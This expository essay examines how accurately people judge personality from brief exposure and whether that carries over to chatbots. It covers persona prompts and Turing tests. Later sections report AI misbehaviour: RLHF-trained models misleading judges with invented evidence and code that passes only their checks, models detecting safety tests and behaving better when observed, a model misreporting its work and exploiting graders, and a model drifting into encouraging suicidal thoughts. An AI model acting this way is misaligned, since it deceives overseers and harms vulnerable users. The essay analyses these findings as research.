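The evidence for an early rise in accuracy for extraversion is fairly solid, as the rise appears in Carney and colleagues' laboratory study, Krzyzaniak and colleagues' online experiment and Brown and Bernieri's conversations. The evidence that accuracy later levels off is weaker. It depends heavily on the comparison between 50 minutes and three hours in a study that divided 180 judges among several conditions, and a small real difference could go undetected in a study of that size. No experiment in the table followed the same people from five seconds to three hours, so any curve covering that whole range combines results from different targets, judges and criteria.

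Some of the odd results may also be due to the small number of people on screen. There were only eight, so one person who seemed conventional for three minutes and then said something original (or the reverse) could produce a trend in the openness results. Accuracy in the online experiment also dipped between three and five minutes. The researchers suspected that some judges, who earned 50 cents for watching and rating all eight videos, had stopped paying attention.

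Fowler and colleagues found that people judged psychopathy more accurately from five seconds than from 20, but on only one of the measures. With several measures and three clip lengths, one reversal is not surprising, so the safer reading is that another 15 seconds didn't help. It is also possible that a shorter clip gives psychopaths less time to charm the viewer, which would fit the finding that narcissists make a good impression on strangers. Extra time doesn't seem to help people detect lies either. In *The impact of thin(ner) slicing on deception detection*, 262 participants tried to tell whether 12 speakers were lying, from clips of 5 to 30 seconds or from the full recording. Their ability to separate liars from truth-tellers did not differ significantly between lengths.

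### What happens during the exposure

Time alone is a crude measure of exposure. Letzring and colleagues also varied the content of the strangers' interactions, and more relevant content made the judgments more accurate. This fits the first of Funder's steps, relevance, because extra time helps only if the topic lets the relevant behaviour occur. Two strangers would learn more about whether the other keeps promises by spending ten minutes on the last time each of them broke one than by discussing train connections for three hours.

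Judgments were no more accurate after three hours than after 50 minutes, possibly because people who have just met stick to safe subjects, so the second and third hours mostly repeat the first. This explanation is speculative, but if it is right, a judge who wants to know more would do better to change the subject before extending the meeting.

Murphy and Hall describe a study of preschoolers in which observers' ratings of personality were more reliable in some tasks than in others. The tasks included telling a story and unwrapping a box that turned out to be empty. Some tasks probably left the children little room to behave differently from one another, so a longer recording of the same task would mainly have added more of the same behaviour.

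Extra material can even make judgments less accurate. Murphy and Hall know of only one study that varied the length of written text, by Hall, Harvey and colleagues (2021). The researchers cut students' two-page accounts of themselves into fifths and gave readers either single fifths or progressively longer portions. Readers who saw more text judged extraversion, agreeableness and openness more accurately, though not at every step. Readers judged emotional stability less accurately from the complete account than from any shorter portion, because the final fifth contained nothing that helped. Dilution, which Dana and colleagues blame for the harm done by interviews, could also explain this. A reader who has a decent impression after four-fifths of the text may give some weight to an uninformative ending.

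The channel also affects what people learn about each other. In *Rich contexts do not always enrich the accuracy of personality judgements*, Wall, Taylor and colleagues had pairs of unacquainted students meet by internet chat, by telephone or face to face. Judgments of extraversion and emotional stability improved as the setting became richer, but richer settings did not always improve accuracy. *Consistency in personality trait judgments across online chatting and offline conversation* reports that a five-minute text chat, tried out on 26 people, conveyed too little because the partners needed time to get to know each other, so the study used ten minutes. Because typing is slow, five minutes of typing and five minutes of talking contain quite different amounts of behaviour, and counting messages or words would be a fairer measure of exposure than counting minutes.

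### Why the opening minutes are a poor sample

The figures in Carney and colleagues' table overstate how accurately people judge a stranger they have just met. The table averages over short clips taken equally from the first, third and fifth minutes of a conversation, whereas a five-second impression in real life comes from the first five seconds.

Judges who saw the first five seconds of a conversation had an accuracy of 0.02 for extraversion, no better than guessing, but those who saw five seconds from the third minute reached 0.42. Judges who watched from the start needed most of the first minute to match that. Their accuracy was 0.15 after 20 seconds, 0.44 after 45 and 0.50 after 60.

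Accuracy in judging intelligence stayed between 0.09 and 0.12 however much of the first minute the judges saw, but reached 0.36 for judges who saw a full minute from the middle of the conversation. Judges who watched all five minutes, including that middle minute, reached only 0.21. This could be chance, since there were only 24 of them. It is also what we would expect if people formed a view of someone's intelligence during the introductions and then failed to revise it.

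Carney and colleagues had predicted that judgments based on the first minute would be less accurate, because strangers are awkward until they settle in. Convention probably contributes too. Nearly everyone opens by smiling, giving a name and asking a polite question, so observers learn more about manners in general than about the person. By the third minute, people's behavior differs more, and one may be telling a story while the other wants to leave.

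Studies that count behaviour instead of asking for impressions support the same conclusion. Murphy and Hall report that clips from the middle of an interaction generally represent the whole better than clips from the beginning or end. In one study of counselling sessions, five-minute clips worked best when taken after the first five minutes. Researchers have started to allow for this in their study designs. In *How Long?* (2025), Murphy, Ruben and colleagues used five earlier sets of recordings and began coding after the first minute in all of them.

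Some behaviour is steady enough that it hardly matters which clip is chosen. For example, people who look at their partner a lot in one minute tend to do so in the next. But in the data that Murphy and Hall review, how much someone talked in one clip did not reasonably predict how much they talked in another clip from the same conversation. A person may be silent for a minute because the other one is answering a question. This is a problem for judging extraversion, because talking a lot is one of the obvious cues.

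Much of this unevenness seems to average out once a clip is two minutes long. *Predictive Validity of Thin-Slice Nonverbal Behavior from Social Interactions* (2019) compared behaviour coded from parts of five-minute videos with behaviour coded from the whole videos. Behaviour from one minute predicted other facts about the people somewhat less well than behaviour from all five, but for five of the six behaviours, the first two minutes predicted them nearly as well as the full video. However, trained coders counting nods are doing a different task from people forming an opinion, and the study had no exposures longer than five minutes.

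The opening of an interaction is a good sample when it includes what is being predicted. Murphy and Hall mention research on medical visits and technical support calls in which the first minute or two helped predict important outcomes for patients and customers. A caller with a broken router quickly finds out whether the technician is listening, and the caller's satisfaction presumably depends on that.

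### A long look at one situation, or a short look at several

In Carney and colleagues' experiment, clips of every length came from one conversation. Watching more of it gives a better idea of how someone behaves with a stranger of the opposite sex in a university laboratory, but not of whether they behave that way elsewhere. A trait is supposed to be a tendency that shows up across situations. For example, when we call a colleague patient, we mean that they are patient with customers, with children and in traffic.

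Suppose, for illustration, that people's talkativeness at a given moment depends equally on their usual talkativeness, the occasion, and chance factors that change from minute to minute. If a judge watches them for *m* minutes on each of *k* occasions, the correlation between the talkativeness the judge observes and their usual talkativeness is 1/√(1 + 1/*k* + 1/(*km*)).

| What the judge sees | Correlation with usual talkativeness |
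|---|---|
| One minute of one occasion | 0.58 |
| Five minutes of one occasion | 0.67 |
| Unlimited time on one occasion | 0.71 |
| One minute on each of five occasions | 0.85 |

Watching a person for longer on a single occasion averages out chance variation in their behavior but not the effect of the occasion itself, so accuracy levels off. Watching them for one minute on each of five occasions gives a more accurate judgment than watching them indefinitely on one. The exact figures depend on the assumption that the trait, the occasion and chance contribute equally to the behavior observed, and the advantage would be much smaller for a trait that hardly varies between occasions.

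Borkenau, Mauer and colleagues (2004) filmed people introducing themselves, telling a joke, solving a logical problem and telling a dramatic story, among other things. According to Carney and colleagues' summary, judges became more accurate as they saw a greater number and variety of these situations. Judges who saw more situations also saw more footage, so the result doesn't fully separate variety from length. But more footage of someone telling jokes wouldn't show how they handle logic.

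Family and friends have spent more time with a person than strangers have, and have seen them in more kinds of situations. *An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) combined many studies comparing observers' ratings of personality with people's own. Closeness to the person improved agreement most for emotional stability and openness, and least for extraversion. A sister has spent thousands more hours with her brother than a stranger has, and she has also seen him lose a job, plan a holiday and lie awake. Seeing him in those situations probably helps her judge a trait such as emotional stability more than the extra hours do, though the two effects are hard to separate in studies of natural acquaintance.

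Observing a person in several situations tests their consistency only if the situations differ in ways that matter for the trait. Five job interviews in different buildings are, for most purposes, the same situation. To learn whether a waiter is polite, it would help to see him with a rude customer, with the dishwasher, and after closing time. Seeing him after closing time is the hardest to arrange, because an observer's presence changes the situation.

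### Confidence grows on its own schedule

People also become more confident in their impressions as they see more of a person, but their confidence may not rise at the same rate as their accuracy. In a classic experiment, Willis and Todorov (2006) showed people photographs of unfamiliar faces for 100 milliseconds, 500 milliseconds or one second. *Accuracy in Judging Others' Personalities* notes that even 100 milliseconds is enough for fairly stable judgments of qualities such as trustworthiness, competence and aggressiveness. Willis and Todorov found that these snap judgments correlated highly with judgments that other people made without a time limit. More time did not significantly raise the correlation, but it did make people more confident.

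Those correlations measure agreement between judges. A larger study tested accuracy.

In *Testing perceivers' accuracy and accuracy awareness when forming personality impressions from faces* (2024), Jaeger, Sleegers and colleagues asked 223 Dutch students to each judge photographs of 20 women with neutral expressions. The students rated each woman on the five main personality traits and, after every rating, gave their confidence on a scale from 1 to 9. As an incentive, the student with the most accurate ratings and the one whose confidence best tracked accuracy each won a €50 voucher.

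Confidence averaged 6.34. The ratings had no detectable relation to the women's self-descriptions. A woman who scored one point higher on a five-point trait scale got ratings 0.01 of a point higher. Students were no more accurate on the ratings they felt sure about than on the others. More confident students weren't more accurate either, and the correlation between a student's average confidence and accuracy was -0.02. Averaging many students' ratings also didn't improve accuracy. Jaeger and colleagues conclude from this and a second study with 423 raters that most people overestimate their accuracy.

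The study did not vary the length of exposure, and students could look at each photograph for as long as they liked, so it doesn't show how fast confidence grows. It does rule out, at least for photographs like these, the idea that people know which of their first impressions to trust. Together with Willis and Todorov's result, it suggests that looking at a face for another half-second can make someone more certain even when there is nothing more to learn.

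A neutral photograph is close to the worst case because it contains so little behaviour. Confidence may be a better guide to accuracy when judges can see more. Jaeger and colleagues mention a 2009 study by Borkenau and others in which judges were most confident about extraversion, the only trait they judged accurately. People in that study could adopt any expression they liked for the camera, and a broad grin may have given the judges a valid cue and a good reason to feel sure. But knowing that extraversion is easier to see than openness doesn't tell a judge which strangers she has misjudged.

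There is less evidence on video. The lie detection study with 262 participants found some evidence that confidence about liars and about truth-tellers differed across clip lengths, although the ability to tell them apart did not. People also often make up their minds before seeing more evidence. In research that Murphy and Hall cite, almost a third of hiring managers said they had decided whether an applicant was suitable within the first five minutes of the interview.

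## Whether findings about people carry over to AI systems

If strangers can judge a teacher better than chance from half a minute of silent video, perhaps users can judge a chatbot from a few messages. The inference seems natural, but it depends on four premises:

1. The target behaves in other conversations much as it does in this one.
2. The cues that judges rely on are tied to the traits they infer.
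3. Nobody has shaped the target to win judges' approval.
4. The target behaves the same way whether or not someone is judging it.

None of these premises is entirely true of people. Job applicants rehearse, narcissists charm strangers, and waiters are more polite when the manager is in the room. Brief impressions of people are still more accurate than chance because the premises are true enough of most people, at least for some traits. Whether the findings carry over to AI systems depends on how much less true the premises are of them, and on which judgments become less accurate as a result.

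### From one conversation to the next

People are less consistent than the word "trait" suggests. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) reports that in a collection of Reddit posts, about 72 to 74% of the variation in 26 trait-related measures was within the same person, and the rest was between people. Some of the variation within people is measurement noise. Even so, if differences between people make up 27% of the total, a single sample of someone's behaviour should correlate about 0.52 (the square root of 0.27) with how they usually behave.

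Language models can be very consistent when their conditions stay the same. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, write a first-person account of a workday 50 times under each set of instructions. Most accounts followed a *persona prompt*, an instruction telling a model what character to play and how to write. The characters had strong, moderate or weak signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Three language models that had not seen the prompts then scored each account from 0 to 36 on a clinical scale. Differences between runs under identical conditions made up only 7.2% of the variation in scores. Five psychologists who rated 20 of the accounts largely agreed with the models' scores.

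So a user who opens another chat with the same model and the same instructions will probably meet much the same character. But that character depends heavily on the instructions. The persona accounted for 89.5% of the variation in scores, and the choice of model for 2.6%. Someone reading these accounts could learn a lot about the prompt but very little about which model wrote them.

The 89.5% partly reflects the design, because the researchers chose personas that were far apart. Among accounts with the same persona, the model explained about a quarter of the remaining variation (2.6 of 10.4 percentage points). That is close to the share for individual people on Reddit, although the two studies measured quite different things. A model may well have something like a character of its own, but its behavior also depends on instructions that users usually didn't write and can't read. The woman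 who asked about her rent was judging a model together with its instructions, so the same model may behave differently in her bank's app.

The characters that models are instructed to play also weaken as a conversation goes on. In a second experiment, the models talked for 18 turns with a partner who only listened and asked simple questions. Between turns 6 and 18, the average rating fell by 3.5 points for the strong persona and 2.4 for the moderate one. The raters scored everything said so far, so the personas were probably even weaker in the later turns alone. The first few turns with an instructed model may therefore exaggerate its character, unlike people's first minute together, which tends to reveal too little about them.

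Asking the model about itself would not have revealed the change, because its questionnaire answers stayed almost the same. Models without a persona gave themselves an average ADHD score of 14.7, while raters gave their accounts 2.2. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) also found that the traits models reported did not reliably match how they acted in tasks that tested qualities such as honesty and risk-taking.

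The subject of the conversation matters too. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studied three open models by having each one play up to 275 characters and recording its average internal activity in each role. The main difference between roles was how closely they resembled the model's default character, a helpful assistant. The researchers used this difference to measure how far a model drifted from that default during a conversation. The models stayed close to it when answering coding and how-to questions, but drifted away when users made emotional disclosures or pressed them to reflect on their own workings. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

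A tester who tries a model on a coding problem therefore sees its behavior at its steadiest. The test is a reasonable guide to how the model will behave in other coding sessions, but a poor guide to how it will behave in a long conversation with someone who is lonely and upset. The three models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may drift less, but a tester couldn't learn whether they do from a coding problem.

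Some evidence also suggests that a model behaves less consistently once a developer builds it into a larger system. *PTCBENCH* (2026) measured models' personalities under neutral conditions and then in imagined settings such as a bar, a campus and a workplace. The neutral scores were stable and reproducible. Changing the setting shifted plain models' scores less than it shifts people's, but it had exaggerated effects on systems built with agent frameworks, software that lets models carry out tasks in several steps. One of these systems, AutoGen, became much less conscientious in several settings.

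*Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) examines whether such shifts are a lack of consistency or the ordinary adjustment that people also make, such as being livelier at a party than at a funeral. Either way, someone judging a chatbot needs to see it in several kinds of conversation.

### Cues that a prompt can set

Many of the cues people give off are hard to fake for long. Someone who doesn't know tenancy law will usually hesitate or contradict themselves when explaining it, and staying friendly with a rude customer takes effort that a cold person seldom keeps up. Other cues, such as a shaking voice, are involuntary. Con artists can control many of these cues, but most people can't or don't bother, so the cues keep some validity.

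A language model can write just as fluently about a law it has invented as about a real one. Just adding a sentence to its prompt can also make it warm, curt or hesitant.

A few words can change how a chatbot comes across. In *Conveying chatbot personality through conversational cues in social media messages*, Heppner, Schiffhauer and Seelmeyer (2024) showed 168 people nine short Twitter-style posts, each with a reply supposedly from a bot. The researchers had written all the replies by hand. In one post, somebody complains about a noisy graphics card, and the plain reply explains that some cards whine harmlessly under heavy load. Another group saw the same explanation after the words "Oh no! I'm sorry to hear that." The table shows average ratings on a seven-point scale.

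| Quality | Plain replies | With friendly words added |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 2.29 | 3.84 |
| Extraversion | 2.74 | 3.95 |
| Openness | 2.86 | 3.97 |
| Agreeableness | 3.95 | 4.90 |
| Competence | 5.45 | 5.43 |
| Trust | 4.99 | 4.97 |

The friendly words changed the bot's apparent personality but had no detectable effect on how competent or trustworthy it seemed. This is to the judges' credit, since the replies contained the same information, but it may not show much discernment. Heppner and colleagues suggest that the bots had no clear task at which they could prove competent or trustworthy. The participants also read the replies without talking to the bot themselves.

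When people do have a task, a chatbot's personality seems to affect how intelligent they think it is as well. Rahman and Desai (2025), in *Vibe Check*, gave 150 American adults up to ten minutes to plan a day in New York with an assistant. All three versions of the assistant ran on GPT-4o, with a prompt that set all five main personality traits to low, medium or high. The prompt used descriptive adjectives and style directions, including some on hedging and punctuation. The medium version scored 4.31 out of 5 for intelligence, compared with 3.88 for the low version and 3.82 for the high one. For trust, the medium version scored 5.79 out of 7 and the low one 5.30. The versions differed most in how much people liked them.

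These effects are modest. The choice of prompt accounted for about 5% of the variation in ratings of intelligence, 4% for trust and 10% for liking. Some of the judgments may also have been right. The low prompt made the assistant low in conscientiousness, and a careless assistant might plan a worse trip, although about as many people completed every step with it (44 of 50) as with the medium one (41) or the high one (45). If its plans were worse, the people who rated it lower had noticed a real flaw in that assistant, but they would still have been wrong to conclude that GPT-4o was less intelligent.

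Prompts don't give designers complete control. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that naming a trait in a prompt doesn't guarantee that it will appear in the dialogue. When the researchers varied the personality, role and style given to models in English and Japanese, the results differed substantially between traits. But a cue can still lose much of its value if whoever writes the prompt can often shift it while the underlying trait stays the same. In Turing tests, a persona prompt can even determine whether a model passes for human.

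The best argument that cues in AI systems still carry information is that style and substance may be linked in a model, so that changing one changes the other. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found such a link. They rewrote replies from real conversations to sound warmer, aiming to keep the content, and trained five models on the result. They then compared each warm model with its original on questions with checkable answers about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

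The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. Training three of the models on cold rewrites of the same replies mostly left accuracy about the same or improved it, which suggests that the warmth, rather than the extra training alone, caused the additional errors.

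Warmth in a model can therefore be a sign of lower accuracy, whereas a judge influenced by the halo effect would expect a kind assistant to be reliable. The study compared models with retrained copies of themselves, so it doesn't show that the warmer of two commercial chatbots is usually less accurate. The loss of accuracy would also be easy to miss in a quick trial, since all but the smallest of the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and school mathematics.

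### Training for approval

People learn to make a good impression, but unlike many language models, they aren't trained on ratings from thousands of strangers. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict those ratings. Developers then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters tend to approve of confident prose, the model will learn to write confidently, even when it is wrong. A user who later takes confidence as a sign of knowledge is relying on a cue that training has exaggerated.

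Raters also approve of correct answers, so the same training might simply make a model better. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure which effect was larger, using two small models that are now long out of date. One chose between two answers to questions about long stories and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs.

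The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers about stories and 10 students with programming experience to judge the code. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. They could consult the story or run the program, and they didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. The researchers checked the judgments of answers against the answer chosen by readers with no time limit, and the judgments of code against a full set of tests. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one built from people's ratings of similar arguments and one from votes on Chatbot Arena, the comparison site later renamed LMArena.

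A *false positive* here is a wrong answer that the judge accepts as correct.

| Task and source of reward | Judges' error rate before RLHF | After | False positives before RLHF | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

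After RLHF, the judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs, while the models' real accuracy barely changed. False positives rose by about 24 points for stories and 18 for programs. In the first row, the judges ended up less accurate than a coin toss.

The evaluators don't seem to have become careless. Those judging stories used the full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process), which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read, so the judges had to rely largely on the argument.

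RLHF removed some of the cues that helped people spot the model's errors, but the errors remained. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which is a good sign that something is wrong. Afterwards, it argued consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The model for code wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed all of the three to five tests a judge typically thought of.

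Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) that much of this may have come from faults in the training. They found that the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens before passing it to the model. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, without the story. A model trained this way could learn to sound right but could not learn to be right about most stories.

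Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the three settings, the one based on Chatbot Arena votes. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose, as it had in their first attempt to reproduce the original result. The newer model or the reasoning step must therefore have made a difference, as well as the missing text.

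Wen and colleagues replied that these limits were deliberate. They argued that real raters often have no time to check a long text, so a reward model that imitates them shouldn't see it either, and that many developers shorten long inputs to save computing power. The first argument describes hurried rating fairly, but it doesn't explain why the model answering the question should be unable to read the story. The original paper also presented its training as standard practice without mentioning either restriction.

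Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study, so it still shows that people given a few minutes were much worse at judging one model than another that was about equally accurate. The experiment no longer supports the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, however, and 24 or 18 points is not a sound estimate for a commercial chatbot. The result for programs holds up somewhat better, because the code cut off only about 30% of the problem descriptions and the critics ran no corrected version of that training. But the reward there was for passing the two simplest tests, so the model was trained to pass almost exactly the checks that the judges would make.

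Both sides accept that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. The critics note that this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback; the best-known case is the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. In their rerun, giving the right answer became a good way to win approval once the model and its trainer could both see the evidence, which suggests that the danger is smaller in such cases. The risk is probably greatest for questions that neither the user nor the original raters could easily check.

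### Behaviour under observation

The last premise matters less for some judgments than for others. Suppose someone uses a chat to predict whether a chatbot will explain tenancy law well next week. She will be reading the answers then too, so the chat is a fair sample even if the model behaves differently when unobserved. It is not a fair sample if she wants to know whether the model can manage her email unsupervised.

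An observer can sometimes watch people without being noticed, but this is harder with a language model, because a test has to reach it as text and invented scenarios often look invented. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, and in 2026 researchers found signs of it in both American and Chinese models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found that Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can tell when someone is evaluating them. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that these models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months.

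Awareness of this kind doesn't show that the models behave differently in tests. A model that often suspects a test may not even be able to tell tests from real use. If it suspected a test in every conversation, it would be right in every test, so researchers also need to measure how often it suspects one when talking to genuine users. A model that does recognise a test may still behave as it would have otherwise. To find out whether its behaviour changes, researchers have to give it the same task with and without a sign that it is a test, and compare what it does.

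In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) tested two of Anthropic's models on a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. In one of the two conditions, the prompt began with an extra line: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

| Model | Took the shortcut without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
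| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

A model can know it is being tested without changing its behaviour much. When the prompt told Fable 5.1 outright that this was a test, the model took the shortcut almost as often as before. Fable 5.2 took it about a fifth as often, a difference that would make an observed sample misleading. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. A model could also have read the extra line as a hint that good behaviour is part of the job, much as an employee might read a notice about company ethics.

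Fable 5.2 at first looked remarkably honest. Its cheating rate was close to zero on most tasks in a larger set built to tempt models into cheating. Its overall average was about 10%, compared with about 30% for the next-best model, Claude Opus 5.5. When the automatic graders flagged it for cheating, peralice skimmed its work, read its explanations and concluded that the graders were probably faulty. A closer look showed that the graders were right. The model's explanations gave slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference mattered. Fable 5.2 also exploited unintended weaknesses in the scoring of an ordinary programming task.

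## Telling an AI from a human in two to fifteen minutes

It took a close comparison of Fable 5.2's explanations with its code to establish that it had cheated. In a Turing test, the experimenter knows from the start who is human and who is an AI. Researchers have run these tests with time limits ranging from under two minutes to fifteen. If longer contact with an AI makes people better judges of it, the improvement should be easy to see in these results.

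The test measures how well people recognise humanlike behaviour, not how well they recognise competence or honesty. A model may have to hide its competence to pass, since a partner who can instantly list the kings of Denmark doesn't seem human. A model that passes is lying about what it is, but only because someone instructed it to. Spotting a model that deceives people for other reasons is a separate problem.

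### Five minutes with one person and one machine

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the largest controlled test of this kind. The researchers recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays research participants. On a split screen, the judge chatted with another participant and an AI system, both trying to convince the judge that they were human. The judge wrote first, nobody could send two messages in a row, and each message was limited to 300 characters. After at most five minutes, the judge said which partner was the human. Each participant played eight games, four as the judge and four as the judge's human partner, and the researchers analysed 1,023 games.

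The AI systems included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Failure to spot even ELIZA would have shown that the judges weren't trying or that the set-up was faulty. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human, so their accuracy is 100% minus that figure. The last column comes from a later study.

| AI system | Students, 5 min | Online workers, 5 min | Online workers, 15 min |
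|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona prompt | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona prompt | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without it | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 28% | 42% | – |
| GPT-4o without it | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Across both groups, judges chose GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt as the human 73% of the time. Guessing would have made them right half the time. This means they could tell the two partners apart but usually labeled them wrongly. In lens model terms, they used cues that were related to the truth, but in the opposite direction from the one they assumed.

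*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* argues that results like this indicate a faulty experiment, because a perfect imitation of a person could win only half the time. That would be true if every person seemed equally human. Jones and Bergen reply that people vary too, so if two real people competed, one might regularly beat the other. A machine that comes closer than most people to a judge's idea of a human will therefore win more than half its games.

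### What the persona prompt changed

Without the persona prompt, judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human only 36% of the time. The model still had a shorter prompt, which included an explanation that this was a Turing test, an instruction to convince the judge that it was human, the instructions given to human players, and some recent news. The persona prompt added a character for the model to play, a young, fairly introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Adding the character raised LLaMa's figure from 38% to 56%.

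This is good evidence that the prompt caused the difference, because the same judges met systems with and without the persona, in random order. The difference is the largest effect in the study. However, the 73% is close to a best case for the machine, because Jones and Bergen first tried five prompts and seven models and kept the combinations that worked best.

Jones and Bergen argue that a machine can't win on superficial tricks alone, since it has to seem more human than at least half of the people it competes with. This isn't entirely convincing, because a judge who expects an AI to be polite and grammatical may well find a slangy 19-year-old more human than a courteous adult typing in full sentences. The real people also had no coaching in how to seem human, and Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that people might have done as well as the model if told to play the same character.

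Some judges even picked ELIZA as the human, and one explained that an AI would not be so rude. Ben Bergen told UC San Diego that models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out how to do so.

### Fifteen minutes

Jones and Bergen ran a separate study with 205 online workers to test whether five minutes was too short. All 396 games lasted the full 15 minutes, and judges exchanged a median of 22 messages with each partner, compared with 8 in the five-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. Judges chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

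Among online workers, LLaMa's share fell from 65% after five minutes to 56% in the longer study, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Either drop could be chance, but together they suggest that judges became about 10 percentage points more accurate, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 18. LLaMa's overall figure was 56% in both studies, but the two aren't directly comparable because the five-minute figure includes students, who were better judges, and the longer study had no students.

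That estimate is rough because it treats every game as independent, although each judge played several, and compares people recruited at different times. Those in the second study may have been more used to chatbots. Even if the extra ten minutes helped, the workers still couldn't reliably recognise LLaMa. They were right 44% of the time, up from 35%, which is no better than guessing.

Comparisons within each study don't settle whether longer conversations make judges more accurate. In the five-minute games, judges who talked to LLaMa for longer were more accurate, while those who talked to ELIZA for longer were less accurate. But judges could end those games whenever they liked. Someone who recognizes ELIZA as a machine within a minute has no reason to continue, so the judges in the long ELIZA games were mostly confused ones. In the 15-minute games, where nobody could leave early, judges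 who exchanged more messages were no more accurate.

In a Finnish experiment reported in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges gave repeated verdicts during the conversation. The researchers expected them to do better than chance, partly because Finnish language and culture should be harder to imitate. Over 36 games, the judges gave 178 verdicts, of which 37% were correct, 39% wrong and 24% undecided. Of their final verdicts, 47% were correct, 44% wrong and 8% undecided. Excluding undecided verdicts, 49% were correct overall and 52% at the end. As the games went on, the judges seem mostly to have become more willing to decide, with little gain in accuracy. Similarly, people who look at a stranger's face for longer become more confident without becoming more accurate.

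### Tests in which judges did better

Some researchers have found that people can spot an AI quite easily. In *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria compared a simple test with an enhanced one. In the simple test, the judge chatted with one partner for two minutes, then said whether it was a person or an AI. In the enhanced test, the judge chatted with a person and an AI side by side for five minutes. The table shows how many judges were right.

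| Test | Plain model | Model told to act human |
|---|---|---|
| Simple: one chat, 2 minutes | 28 of 41 (68%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Enhanced: two chats, 5 minutes | 27 of 29 (93%) | 22 of 31 (71%) |

The test statistics printed in the paper don't follow from these counts. Recalculated from the counts, the *p*-values are about 0.01 for the plain model and 0.02 for the other, so both differences between the tests are still unlikely to be due to chance.

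The enhanced test gave judges more time and a second partner for comparison. It also doubled their bonus for a correct answer from $0.50 to $1.00 and used a quiz to filter out people who hadn't read the instructions. The human partner earned the same bonus when the judge was right, so the two people were working together to identify the AI. Any of these changes could have helped the judges, and it is hard to say which did.

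The two scores don't measure quite the same thing either. In the simple test, every partner was an AI, so a judge who called everyone a machine would have scored 100%. The 68% and 44% therefore reflect both the ability to recognise an AI and a general readiness to suspect one, and the data can't separate the two. Having judges choose between two partners avoids this problem.

The model was Llama 3.2 1B, which has about one four-hundredth as many parameters as the LLaMa in the UC San Diego study. Small models easily lose track of a conversation, and five minutes gives them more chances to do so. Even so, when told to act human, the model fooled 23 of 41 people in two minutes. The simple test was modelled on an earlier online game, *Human or Not?*, which had over 1.5 million players. According to the summary in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026), its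 players had two minutes and were right 68% of the time overall, but only 60% when their partner was a bot.

Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) gave judges as long as they wanted in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, a study designed to follow Alan Turing's 1950 description as closely as possible. They point out that Turing never set a time limit for the game. The customary five minutes come from his forecast that, in about fifty years, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questions. Each judge sat between two laptops in their laboratory at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, one connected to a student in another room and the other to GPT-4-Turbo. The judge identified the machine in 36 of 37 games.

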